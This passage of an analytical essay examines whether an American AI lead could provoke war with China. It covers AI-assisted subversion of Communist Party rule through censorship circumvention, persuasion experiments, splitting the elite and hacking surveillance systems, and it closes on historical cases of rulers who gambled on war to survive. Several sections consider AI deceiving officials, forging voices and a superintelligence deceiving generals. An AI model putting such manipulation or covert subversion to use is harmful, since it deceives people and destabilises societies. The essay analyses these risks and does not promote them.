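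No past case involved two large nuclear powers and a mainly civilian technology. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful research and international inspectors monitored it. But Iraq's economy did not depend on the reactor, whereas an attack on a country's largest data centres could also disrupt its banks, hospitals and factories. The victim would find it hard to treat such an attack as limited. Great powers have also gone to war because they feared other kinds of decline, as Germany arguably did in 1914 and Japan did in 1941, but neither war began with an attack on a weapons programme.

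Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also think war is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, but that leaders might accept a risk like Kennedy's if the rival's AI were obviously going through an intelligence explosion. By then, a government that had doubted the danger for years might have only weeks to decide, far less time than Washington had to think about the Chinese bomb.

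## Whether an American AI lead could undermine Communist Party rule

The United States could use an AI lead against the Chinese Communist Party in two ways. It could defeat or disarm China and then remove the government, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945. Or it could help Chinese people bring the party down themselves, while China's army and nuclear weapons stayed intact. This second approach, subversion, depends on the cooperation of Chinese citizens, officials or soldiers rather than on military strength. China's nuclear weapons offer little protection against it, because Beijing could hardly threaten a nuclear strike in response to a chatbot whose owner it could not identify.

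AI could help with subversion in at least five ways, and each needs several further steps before the party loses power:

| Route | What would have to follow | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored information and AI tools | People look for political news, believe it, pass it on and act on it together | Getting people to look |
| Tailored persuasion | Many people listen, change their minds for good and take risks together | Getting people to listen, and later to act |
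| Exposing or dividing the elite | Officials form rival camps, and one camp wins over part of the army | Winning over soldiers |
| Disrupting censorship and surveillance | Protests grow during the disruption, and the police and army fail to stop them | Winning before the systems recover |
| The example of a richer, freer rival | People blame the party for the gap and demand a different government | Turning envy into revolt |

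A government can lose most of its public support and still rule for years if its soldiers obey, so each of these routes must eventually weaken the army's obedience to succeed.

### Information that few people look for

China's internet filtering system, the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign news and social media sites, and the leading American AI companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. A large AI lead might help Americans get past the firewall, for example with software that finds new ways to disguise internet traffic faster than censors can learn to recognise them. Americans could also smuggle in models small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, to answer political questions it had avoided, and released the new version for anyone to download.

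Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when getting past the firewall costs nothing. Between 2015 and 2017 they gave free software for this to about two-thirds of a group of roughly 1,400 university students in Beijing, and tracked which foreign sites the students visited. Chen and Yang's 2018 draft reports that nearly half never used it. Among students who got no further encouragement, fewer than 5% used it to read foreign news, according to a summary from a Stanford research centre, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*

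In the first four months, other students also received newsletters about foreign sites and took quizzes with small cash prizes. They went from almost never reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading foreign news after the prizes stopped. By the end they reported 21.3% less trust in the government than students who had not seen the uncensored internet, and they were more willing to act for political change. Access and encouragement together had a moderate overall effect, moving the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th when Chen and Yang ranked all the students by their knowledge, attitudes and plans.

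Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the students away from foreign news, because a few months of encouragement had such lasting effects. They think the students had underestimated the value of that news. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

The students' knowledge did not spread far. If one student read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, censorship would keep working even if many more students got free access. But if every student also got the encouragement, enough would start reading to inform the whole student body.

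AI could supply that encouragement. Researchers can write newsletters and quizzes for a few hundred students, while a chatbot could write them for hundreds of millions of people, who might first open it to ask a medical question or get help with homework. Trying to ban a popular assistant could also backfire. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, who found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got circumvention tools and then used them to visit other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time.

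More people would go to that trouble for an American assistant if it were much better than the Chinese ones. As long as Chinese models are only months behind, the party can offer its citizens assistants that are nearly as good but censor information about the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. A gap of several years would make the American assistant much harder to resist.

### Persuasion works on people who listen

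AI is already very good at changing the minds of people who agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

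AI was more persuasive mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and contained far more factual claims. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, so it might be more effective on subjects that Chinese censors have kept out of public discussion.

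But most of the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, and the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

An American operation in China would also have to hide its purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared hidden and open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, while two other groups used an ordinary chatbot. People in one of those two groups then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. A government can't make people sit through open persuasion, so the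 1-point effect is probably the better guide to what a covert campaign could do.

Better targeting may not help much. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that tailoring messages to each person, or letting people discuss the issue with the AI, was much more persuasive than one generic message.

Outside experiments, few people reply to chatbots that try to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign during the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters responded to the chatbot. If an American operation messaged 100 million people in China, got the same share to reply, and changed the minds of 21% of those who did, it would win over 357,000 people. If only a seventh of them kept their new view, roughly the share of the effect that lasted in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 51,000 would remain,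 or one in every 2,000 people contacted. The operation could try again, and a better AI might get more replies. But all these figures come from democracies, where nobody risks arrest for answering a chatbot.

Those 51,000 people would then have to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI got people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did, but detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. Signing a petition in Britain is safe and takes a minute, whereas joining an anti-government protest in China can lead to prison.

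### From private doubt to public revolt

The party may already have many more silent opponents than it admits. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly. They then used list experiments, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Only some of the lists include the sensitive statement, so researchers can estimate how many people agree with it without learning any one person's answer. Measured this way, support was between 50% and 70%. If that is right, hundreds of millions of people already have doubts about the party and would not need to be persuaded to doubt it.

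Chinese citizens who oppose the Party have good reason to keep quiet, because protesting is much riskier in a crowd of ten than in a crowd of a million. People who would all protest together may therefore all stay at home, each waiting for the others. AI could make a revolt easier by showing people how many others share their views, or by helping them organise out of sight of the police.

Chinese censors seem to worry more about collective action than about complaints. Chen and Yang cite research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts which found that censors give priority to removing posts connected to collective action. When people in several cities protested against pandemic lockdowns in November 2022, some of the crowds called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police tracked down some of the protesters, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but the party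 stayed in power.

### Splitting the elite

A split among leaders or generals would be more dangerous to the party than a street protest. AI could help cause one by searching leaked bank records for hidden fortunes, or by imitating an official's voice well enough to turn colleagues against each other. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which deceives them. Experiments on how chatbots argue about public policy test persuasion, so they give little idea of how well AI could deceive or blackmail a few dozen powerful people.

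True revelations have done the party little harm so far. In October 2012 *The New York Times* reported that relatives of Premier Wen Jiabao had controlled assets worth at least $2.7 billion. China blocked the newspaper's website, and Wen retired on schedule five months later. Officials with similar secrets have no reason to welcome an uprising against corruption.

Even a real split in the party and the army may not end Communist Party rule. During the 1989 protests, the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed the use of force and lost his post. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops into Beijing and went to prison. Other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

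The Chinese army answers to the party rather than to the state, through a commission that Xi chairs, and political officers serve alongside its commanders. Xi does not seem to take the army's loyalty for granted. The party expelled one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, He Weidong, in October 2025 and put the other, Zhang Youxia, under investigation three months later. With senior generals already under suspicion, a forged message might be enough to ruin another. An American operation could weaken the army this way, but that would fall far short of bringing down the government.

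### What covert regime change has achieved

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open American attempts to remove foreign governments between 1947 and 1989 (discussed with O'Rourke in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues 2021, *Roundtable 13-3*). Only 39% of the covert attempts replaced the leader. Covert attempts were most likely to succeed against weak democracies that were already American allies. Efforts to break up the Soviet bloc, a much closer parallel to China, failed.

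*Stay Out of the Regime Change Business* (Denison 2020) explains that the CIA succeeded in France and Italy mostly by giving money to parties that were already popular and helping them keep the communists from winning elections. In Albania it had to overthrow a hostile government instead. It trained exiles and sent them home to start an uprising, but Albanian forces captured or killed them, partly because Soviet intelligence knew where they would land. The CIA's radio broadcasts started at 4 p.m., two hours before the government switched on the country's electricity. The exiles also had little hope of popular support because some of their leaders had collaborated with the fascists who occupied Albania during the Second World War.

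An AI that knew Albania well would have caught the mistake about the electricity and might have warned against the collaborators, but it could not have given the CIA a popular opposition to work with. O'Rourke argues that a government attempts regime change only when it sees a plausible alternative to the current rulers, ideally one that could run the country and already has support there. China has no legal opposition party, and its exiled dissidents have little following at home. AI could quickly write a new party's manifesto, but the party would still need a leader Chinese people trusted.

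O'Rourke also found that governments that survived an American attempt to overthrow them were more likely to get into a military dispute with the United States over the following decade. American leaders kept trying anyway, partly because covert operations were cheap and local allies ran most of the risks. AI would make such operations even cheaper, so Beijing could reasonably expect more of them even if their chances of success stayed low.

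### Switching off the censors

Hackers might try to disable the party's systems of control, which are far from secure. In 2022 someone offered to sell records on about a billion people, apparently copied from a Shanghai police database. OpenAI's latest models have since broken into a well-protected test network in every completed run, although nobody was actively defending it. A similar attack on the party's systems could let banned posts through, disable police cameras or erase files on dissidents.

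But the party had already ruled for more than fifty years when the Great Firewall began operating in 2003, and the army suppressed the 1989 protests without facial recognition. Engineers would also start repairing the damage within hours. The attack would be useful mainly if large protests were already under way, and the government could then shut down the internet itself. It cut off most of Xinjiang from the internet for about ten months after the riots of July 2009. A nationwide shutdown today would stop many payments and deliveries, but a party that feared losing power might accept that.

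### The example of a richer, freer rival

If AI made Americans much richer than Chinese people, the comparison might discredit the Communist Party even if Washington ran no secret operation and did not intend that result.

Evidence from divided Germany suggests that an American AI lead is less likely to undermine Communist Party rule than one might expect. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden who could not. Those who could watch it were more satisfied with their lives and their government, perhaps because it entertained them. Something similar may happen in China. Chen and Yang mention a study by Huang and Yeh in which Chinese readers thought better of their own country after reading selected foreign articles about other societies.

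People who envy a richer country can move there. The students in Chen and Yang's experiment who started reading foreign news were 64% more likely than others to plan on graduate school abroad. When such people leave, their government loses talent, but it also loses some of the people most likely to oppose it.

American wealth might also look less attractive if AI put millions of Americans out of work or made their politics angrier. Anthropic treats political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts on which the United States and China compete.

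The comparison might matter more to leaders than to the public. In the 1980s Soviet leaders tried to reform their political system partly because their economy was falling behind, and they lost control of the reforms. Chinese leaders could try to avoid this by copying American technology without changing their political system.

### AI in the party's hands

The party has also been using AI for years. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) compared reports of unrest with Chinese government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area. When conditions such as good weather later favoured protest, places that had bought more of it had less unrest than others. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software for both government and commercial customers. Control of the population and a stronger AI industry therefore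 helped each other, at least in the decade before modern chatbots.

Anthropic describes how police in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control people on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. Language models also make it easier to police speech. A filter that looks for forbidden words misses irony and coded jokes, but a good model can detect both. China also censors the models themselves. Under 2023 rules, public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them.

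The party can censor an American influence operation without having the world's best AI. The operation's AI would have to win people over while evading censors, whereas a censor only has to recognise a forbidden subject. Chinese models can already do that well, so an American lead of a few months would probably change little.

A much larger lead could matter more if the party replaced many of its police and soldiers with machines. The party would have less to fear from a mutiny, but an attacker who gained control of the machines would no longer have to persuade anyone. As the party relied more on these machines, its survival would depend more on keeping a superior foreign AI out of them.

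### Open societies are exposed too

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon warns that AI would give individuals and small groups, as well as governments, the means of "mass subversion." They could campaign more effectively to make people distrust one another and their institutions, and a divided society finds it harder to act together, even to deal with AI. Fearon thinks social media has already split people in democracies into groups with incompatible beliefs about basic facts.

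By this argument, the United States would not be the only country with the best tools for subversion, and it would be an easier target than China because it has no national firewall. In *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot that they introduced as either American or Chinese, though it was always OpenAI's GPT-4o. People who thought it was Chinese trusted its intentions less, but they changed their minds about as much. GPT-4o was released in 2024, so a country would not need to lead in AI to run a persuasion campaign.

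However, foreign campaigns against democracies have achieved little so far. Tadepalli notes that the first five influence operations OpenAI exposed, including some from Russia, China and Iran, all failed to reach a real audience. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Getting people to listen is difficult, which protects Americans as well as the Communist Party.

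The spread of these tools also makes it harder to tell who is behind a campaign. An exile group or a few hackers could run one that looked like the work of the CIA, and Beijing might then blame Washington for an operation that no American official had ordered.

### When the threat would be real

To bring down the party, an American AI would have to reach people despite the censors, change their minds, get them to act together, split the leadership and keep enough of the army out of the fight. If each step had a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 3% of the time. But a banking collapse or a disputed succession could make every step easier. If each then had an 80% chance, all five would succeed about a third of the time. American AI would therefore be most dangerous to the party during a crisis that began for other reasons.

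AI far beyond today's could also change the party's chances of staying in power. Fearon accepts that little could be done about an AI able to persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted, but considers the idea "fanciful" and expects more division and distrust instead. The persuasion experiments support this judgement for present models, but they can't show what a superintelligence could do, especially if it could hack the party's computers or deceive its generals instead of arguing with China's citizens.

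Chinese leaders could fear subversion even if it were unlikely to succeed. Citizens who hide their opinions from pollsters also hide them from the government, so the party does not know how much support it has. East Germany's rulers looked secure in the summer of 1989 and had lost control by the end of the year. Denison points out that Russia and China treat regime change by the United States as a real threat in their military planning. Washington has little chance of persuading them otherwise, because American aid programmes and support for civil society look to them like preparations for a coup.

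American AI companies can add to that suspicion without meaning to. Anthropic describes the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments, though it also says it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. If protests broke out in Shanghai while American AI was far ahead, Washington could not prove that it had nothing to do with them.

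## Threats to a ruler's survival as causes of war

A Chinese leader who blamed American AI for protests in Shanghai could respond without going to war, for example by arresting the organisers, cutting off the internet, bargaining with Washington or asking Moscow for help. Most rulers who fear for their position choose responses like these. But some start wars, or refuse to end them, even when they are unlikely to win, and this can be rational for a ruler with nothing left to lose.

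### Gambling for survival

Suppose a ruler is losing a war and could end it by giving up a province, but rivals at home would then stage a coup and send the ruler to prison. If the war goes on, the country has a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of losing its capital. Let victory be worth 10 to the country, losing the province −10 and losing the capital −100. Settling is then better for the country, at −10 compared with an average of −78 for fighting on. But the ruler is certain to go to prison after settling, and has a 20% chance of staying in power by fighting on. If prison after a small defeat is about as bad as prison after a large one, the ruler will fight on.

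Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model a war in which citizens know less than their leader about how the fighting is likely to go. The citizens therefore have to judge by results, and they remove leaders who lose. The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting foolish wars, but it also gives them a reason to continue a war that is going badly. The same gamble is called gambling for survival when the ruler's freedom or life is at stake.

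The gamble makes sense only if a moderate defeat would end badly for the ruler. If the ruler in the example had a 60% chance of keeping power after giving up the province, settling would be safer. If former leaders usually retired in comfort, few rulers would risk losing the capital to stay in office.

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) uses this difference to explain why some governments keep fighting after their prospects have collapsed. Democratic leaders may lose office after a small defeat but rarely suffer anything worse. Highly repressive dictators can often survive a small defeat by crushing their critics, so they have good reason to settle before it becomes a large one. The most dangerous governments are those in between, which shut much of the public out of power but cannot fully suppress it. Their leaders risk exile, prison or death after a defeat of any size. Goemans found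 that wars lasted longer when a government of this kind was on the losing side.

Imperial Germany is the main example. Its leaders clung to ambitious war aims as victory became less likely, partly because they thought only a great victory would hold off political reform at home. In February 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. But the navy had promised that submarines would defeat Britain within months, so fear for the regime was not the only reason.

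Prorok (2013) argues that in civil wars, leaders whom people blame for starting the war are more likely to be punished if it goes badly, which gives them a reason to prolong it. A successor can more easily blame someone else for the war and settle.

### What the data on leaders show

A ruler who starts a war to survive must believe that peace is also dangerous. But in an early statistical study, *Peace Through Insecurity*, Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely than secure leaders to start international crises.

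That result does not distinguish between a prime minister who expects to lose an election and a dictator who expects a coup. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) shows that what happens to leaders after they lose office depends heavily on how they lose it. Chiozza and Goemans therefore separated the two risks in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), using data on leaders since 1919. They found that leaders at higher risk of removal by force were more likely to start conflicts, while those who risked only an ordinary loss of office were not. A threatened ruler can benefit from a war without winning it, for example by sending disloyal generals to the front, far from the capital.

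Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, report that about 41% of autocrats suffer exile, prison or death within a year of losing office, compared with about 7% of democratic leaders. In their model, a leader will concede more to avoid a war if the outcome has little effect on who stays in power and if losing power isn't dangerous. They found that the model helped predict which kinds of dictatorship fought more often.

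Researchers can't observe a leader's risk of a coup directly, so they estimate it from signs such as unrest, economic growth and how the leader came to power. Some of these may cause conflict for reasons unrelated to coup risk. Most of the conflicts in the data were also far smaller than a war between great powers.

The political scientist Jessica Weeks looks instead at who can punish a ruler. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) compares how often different kinds of dictatorship started military conflicts. The types depend on whether other powerful people can remove the leader, and on whether civilians or officers run the regime:

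| | Civilian regime | Military regime |
|---|---|---|
| Others at the top can remove the leader | Party "machine", about as peaceful as a democracy | Junta, more warlike |
| Nobody can easily remove the leader | "Boss", more warlike | "Strongman", more warlike |

Civilian officials tend to be more sceptical of force than military officers are. Bosses and strongmen, whom political scientists call personalist rulers, have silenced the people who might object. Weeks adds in *Dictators at War and Peace* that some authoritarian leaders can survive all but the most serious defeats.

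This is hard to reconcile with gambling for survival. Chiozza and Goemans think rulers fight because they could lose their lives if they keep the peace, while Weeks thinks personalist rulers fight partly because they would probably survive a failed war. Each may be right about different rulers. China since Mao has usually been classified as a party machine, though Xi's concentration of power makes it harder to classify. Weeks's results also suggest that trying to overthrow a party machine is risky, because a general or a strongman might replace it. A reviewer of Weeks's book, writing in a roundtable published by the international security research forum ISSF, concludes that the United States need not turn every dictatorship into a democracy to have a peaceful world.

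### Insecure rulers who made peace

China's record is the best evidence that insecurity can lead to compromise. *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (Fravel, 2005) examined the 23 territorial disputes China had been involved in since 1949. China had settled 17 of them, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. Weakness relative to its neighbours does not explain these compromises, because China compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s, when its power was growing quickly.

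The timing of China's offers fits trouble at home much better. Fravel traces them to the revolt in Tibet, the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the upheaval after the Tiananmen protests and separatist violence in Xinjiang. Most of the disputed land lay next to regions where ethnic minorities lived and Beijing's control was weak. A neighbour could shelter rebels or turn them away, so China traded land for help. In 2002, China accepted about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed from Tajikistan, while Central Asian governments helped it suppress Uyghur separatists.

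Fravel uses the term "diversionary peace" for cases where trouble at home leads a government to compromise in a territorial dispute. A government in such a dispute can escalate, compromise or wait, and waiting usually has the fewest drawbacks. Trouble at home makes waiting less attractive, because the government now needs its neighbour's cooperation. It may also want to spend less on defence, gain recognition abroad, or stop other countries from exploiting its weakness. The resulting peace is not necessarily benign, since better relations abroad can make repression at home easier.

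Other threatened rulers have looked for a patron. Bashar al-Assad relied on Iran and Russia to fight a foreign-backed rebellion, and fled to Moscow when his army collapsed in December 2024. A ruler can also bargain for a safe retirement. Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in Chile in 1988 and left the presidency in 1990, but he remained head of the army for another eight years, which made it much less dangerous for him to give up the presidency.

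However, China went to war with India in October 1962, while it was still recovering from the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Chinese leaders believed that India was helping Tibetan rebels, and Indian troops were setting up posts on disputed land. Between that month and November 1963, China also signed border agreements with North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan.

*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) finds that China has usually used force in territorial disputes when its bargaining power was declining, because its rival was gaining land or the local military balance was shifting against it. This is the preventive motive on a small scale. An American AI lead could both make China's government less secure and weaken its bargaining position, so the two findings imply opposite Chinese responses.

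### Wars to distract the public

According to the theory of diversionary war, unpopular leaders start wars so that the public will rally behind them. These leaders need not be in personal danger. The evidence for the theory is weak. Jack Levy pointed out in 1989 that historians often saw diversion behind individual wars, but statistical studies found no consistent link between trouble at home and conflict abroad. The boost in popularity from a war can also be brief. President George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89% after the Gulf War of 1991, but he lost the election the following year.

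Defenders of the theory reply that foreign governments can see when a leader is in trouble and avoid giving that leader an excuse to fight, so the wars that would have proved the theory never happen. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test. Fravel's findings offer a simpler explanation for the missing wars, that cooperation often does more than a war to keep a troubled government in power.

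### Threats from home, from abroad or from both

A ruler can lose power through a domestic coup or revolt, a foreign invasion, or a foreign state's support for domestic opponents. The type of threat affects what a war could achieve. Attacking a neighbour doesn't remove domestic plotters, though it may make the ruler more popular or keep the army busy. Force might end a threat of invasion. If a foreign state is helping domestic opponents, the ruler can repress the opponents, bargain with the foreign state or fight it.

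Rulers sometimes confuse these threats. They have strong incentives to call a domestic movement a foreign plot, and some come to believe it.

### Argentina, 1982

By early 1982, the military junta that had ruled Argentina since 1976 was in trouble. Inflation was above 100%, the economy was shrinking, and the armed forces had killed thousands of people whose families wanted answers. On 30 March, unions held the largest protest yet against the junta. Three days later, Argentine troops landed on the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina had long claimed, and cheering crowds filled the square in Buenos Aires where the unions had protested.

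The dates don't neatly fit a diversionary war, although the invasion otherwise looks like a typical one. The navy had started planning it in December 1981, and the junta made the final decision on 26 March, before the protest. A quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the British island of South Georgia had prompted Britain to send a ship, and the junta feared that reinforcements would soon make a landing much harder. In the later article *The Limits of Diversion* (2010), Fravel prefers the explanation that the junta acted because its chance was disappearing.

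Domestic politics still influenced Argentina's decision to invade the Falklands in 1982. An official inquiry led by General Benjamín Rattenbach found that the decision was partly influenced by a wish to revive the regime's fortunes. But the junta did not think it was risking everything. Its president, General Leopoldo Galtieri, later told the journalist Oriana Fallaci that he had considered a British military response very unlikely.

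Gambling for survival explains why Argentina stayed in the Falklands for the next two months better than it explains the landing. According to the memoirs of Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, Galtieri said he would not last a week if he withdrew both his troops and his officials from the islands. Argentina fought on and lost, and Galtieri fell within days of the surrender. He later went to prison for mishandling the war.

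### Iraq, 1990

Iraq's eight-year war with Iran left it with about $80 billion of foreign debt and a huge army that it could not easily send home to unemployment. The price of oil fell from about $20 a barrel in January 1990 to about $15 in June, partly because Kuwait was producing more than its quota. In May, Saddam Hussein told other Arab leaders that this was a kind of war against Iraq, and that each dollar off the price cost his country $1 billion a year.

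Throughout the 1980s, Saddam suspected the United States of plotting against him, and he said so in private as well as in speeches. Hal Brands and David Palkki show this in *Conspiring Bastards* (2012), using his government's recordings of its meetings, which American forces captured in 2003. Gregory Gause argues in *Iraq's Decisions to Go to War, 1980 and 1990* (2002) that Saddam attacked Kuwait because he thought foreign enemies were using economic pressure to bring him down. On this view, he faced a threat to both Iraq's prosperity and his hold on power, though he imagined much of it.

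Greed could also explain the invasion. Kuwait was rich and almost defenceless, and seizing it gave Saddam control of about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves and cancelled a large debt. The two motives are hard to separate, because the oil money would also have helped him stay in power. His style of rule also made a mistake more likely. The army's chief of staff, for example, later said he learned of the invasion only after it began.

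Saddam refused to leave Kuwait before the American-led coalition attacked in January 1991. Rebels then rose up in most of Iraq's provinces, but he crushed them and ruled for another 12 years. His survival after defeat fits Weeks's account better than Goemans's.

### China, 1950

The People's Republic of China was one year old when American troops advanced into North Korea in October 1950. It had no nuclear weapons, while the United States had about 300. Chinese troops still began crossing the Yalu River on 19 October to fight the Americans.

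Mao Zedong explained why China should enter the Korean War in a telegram to Premier Zhou Enlai on 13 October. If China stayed out and the Americans reached the Yalu, he argued, its enemies at home and abroad would grow bolder, and China would have to keep a large army in the north-east. The Communists were still fighting remnants of the defeated Nationalists inside China. To suppress enemies at home, they also started a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" that month, in which they executed about 700,000 people by the government's own count.

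Fear of domestic enemies could also be a reason to stay out of a war. In a message that the Soviet ambassador passed to Stalin on 3 October, Mao held back from sending troops to Korea because China needed peace, its people were tired of war, and intervention might lead to open war with the United States. Chinese archives contain a draft dated 2 October in which he promised troops, but he seems not to have sent that draft. Stalin urged him to intervene, arguing that if war was inevitable, it was better to fight now than in a few years, when Japan would be strong again and allied with the United States.

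Historians disagree about which motive was strongest. Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) emphasises the security of the border. Chen Jian's *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) argues that Mao also wanted to mobilise the country for revolution and restore its standing in the world. Regime survival was clearly part of the decision. Mao was in no danger of losing power that autumn, but he feared what a hostile army across the border would do to his still weak government.

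Of the four cases, this one most resembles a war between the United States and China over AI. A Chinese leader has already fought a nuclear superpower partly to protect the regime. But China had a nuclear-armed ally, and both sides kept the fighting inside Korea.

### Austria-Hungary, 1914

The Austro-Hungarian Empire governed about a dozen nationalities, and nationalism threatened to break it up. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, had Russian support and appealed to the empire's South Slavs. After a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the throne, Franz Ferdinand, on 28 June 1914, officials in Vienna feared that doing nothing would invite the empire's collapse.

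The minutes of a meeting on 7 July 1914 show that every Austro-Hungarian minister present except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, thought a purely diplomatic victory over Serbia would be worthless. Tisza agreed to an ultimatum a week later, once his colleagues accepted that the empire would not annex much Serbian land. The chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had urged war with Serbia about 25 times in 1913 alone. In a private letter on the day Archduke Franz Ferdinand was murdered, he predicted that a war would be hopeless but thought that so old an empire and army could not perish without glory.

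Conrad's letter is an unusually clear statement of the gamble. But his colleagues were more hopeful, because Germany had promised its support on 5 July, which they thought might keep Russia out. Historians who follow Fritz Fischer put most of the blame for the war on Berlin, but Samuel Williamson argues in *Austria-Hungary and the Origins of the First World War* (1991) that Vienna made its own decision to attack Serbia.

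In 1914, Emperor Franz Joseph and his ministers feared for the dynasty and the state. Data on leaders' personal fates would miss this kind of danger, because the emperor, who was 83, was not about to be jailed. The First World War destroyed both the dynasty and the state, and his successor died in exile.

### What a rival's AI would share with these threats

The judgments in this table describe what the rulers believed when they went to war:

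| | Where the threat came from | How soon they had to act | What giving way would bring | Their chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Mostly home | Days, before Britain sent reinforcements | Loss of office, perhaps trials | Good, since they expected Britain not to fight |
| Iraq | Home and abroad | Months, as money ran out | A coup and probably death | Very good against Kuwait |
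| China | Abroad, with enemies at home | Weeks | A weaker government beside a hostile army | Fair, with more soldiers and Soviet help |
| Austria-Hungary | Abroad, with support inside the empire | Weeks | Slow collapse | Good against Serbia alone |

All four cases ended in war, so they can't show how often the same fears led to peace. The hope of winning is the only feature they all clearly share. Only Saddam plausibly expected to die if he gave way, and in Argentina the threat was mostly domestic. A ruler gambling for survival may have to accept bad odds, but it is hard to find one who started a war with no hope of winning; even Conrad had a powerful ally.

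A rival's superhuman AI would endanger peace more than most of the crises Fravel describes, because the threat would come from abroad. China could persuade Tajikistan to turn away rebels by offering concessions, because Tajikistan had little interest in helping them. If American AI were the danger, Beijing would have to persuade the United States to hold back, even though the United States would gain the most from using it. If the AI worked through Chinese dissidents, the party could still repress them, at least at first.

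A leader worried about a rival's AI would have a much less clear deadline for acting than Mao had in 1950, when he could follow the American advance on a map. Since AI progress is hard for outsiders to see, the leader might wait until a public announcement or a spy's report suddenly convinced them, perhaps wrongly, that time was running out.

Whether Chinese leaders would have a safe exit depends on what they think Washington would do with its lead. They could give way and stay in power if they expected slower growth and less influence, but American promises might not reassure them if they expected to be overthrown. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. China, however, would keep its nuclear weapons in any such deal,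 so it would not have to rely on American promises alone.

The comparison is weakest on the chance of winning. Mao only had to drive the American army away from his border, and a Chinese attack on American AI could have a similarly limited aim, such as a two-year delay. But bombing data centres on American soil could start a war that killed the ruler, and in the earlier calculation that risk removes the survival motive for fighting. Sabotage would carry less of this risk. A blockade of Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might also carry less, though American forces might well fight to break it.

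A threatened government can also try to avoid war by warning its rival. On 3 October 1950 Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American officials thought he was bluffing, and on 15 October General Douglas MacArthur assured President Truman that there was very little chance of Chinese intervention. Beijing might find it even harder to make Washington believe a warning about an AI model, especially if American officials did not think the model threatened the Communist Party.

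## What the United States would lose with its primacy

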